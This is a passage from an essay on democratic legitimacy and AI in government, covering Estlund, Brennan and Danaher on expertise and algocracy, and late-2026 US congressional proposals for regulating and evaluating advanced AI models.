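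Estlund thinks knowledge matters in politics, and he defends democracy partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would. His objection is that political power needs a justification every reasonable citizen could accept, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Any test of wisdom might also contain a bias that nobody has noticed. The objection is especially strong for AI, because people would have to agree on which decisions are good before they could measure whether a system makes them. A benchmark can show that a model predicts unemployment well, but it can't settle how much unemployment a country should accept to reduce inflation.

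Jason Brennan, another philosopher, replies that citizens also have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. If a country's voters were about to cause a disaster that an AI could prevent, following Estlund's principle might seem harmful. But voters can get much of the benefit without giving up authority. Parliaments already leave interest rates to central banks, and they can change the law if a bank does badly. An AI adviser could have a similar position, provided someone can still overrule it and knows enough to tell when they should.

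John Danaher doubts that this last condition will hold. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he worries about a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can decide. Governments and companies may hide how they collect and use data, and people may be unable to follow an algorithm's reasoning even when they can see all of it. Danaher considers the second problem harder because publishing the details won't solve it. He thinks citizens need to be able to understand and take part in decisions, and he is pessimistic about both resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them.

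Late 2026 provided an example of each. Anyone can download the Riemann proof, but very few people can follow it. Many cryptographers could probably follow the secret encryption findings, but they aren't allowed to see them. The proof needs better explanations, while more openness would help with the encryption findings.

Members of the US Congress have proposed giving the government more expertise of its own. By 4 December 2026 there were three major proposals, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act,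 a discussion draft, would give the government the most access by placing its evaluators inside AI companies.

Such evaluators could inspect unreleased models without a company's invitation, and they would answer to officials voters can remove. Voters would still have to trust them about anything secret, as they now have to trust the NSA. The government would also have to compete with the companies that build these models to hire people able to judge them, even though the models outperform most experts. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in about two months.
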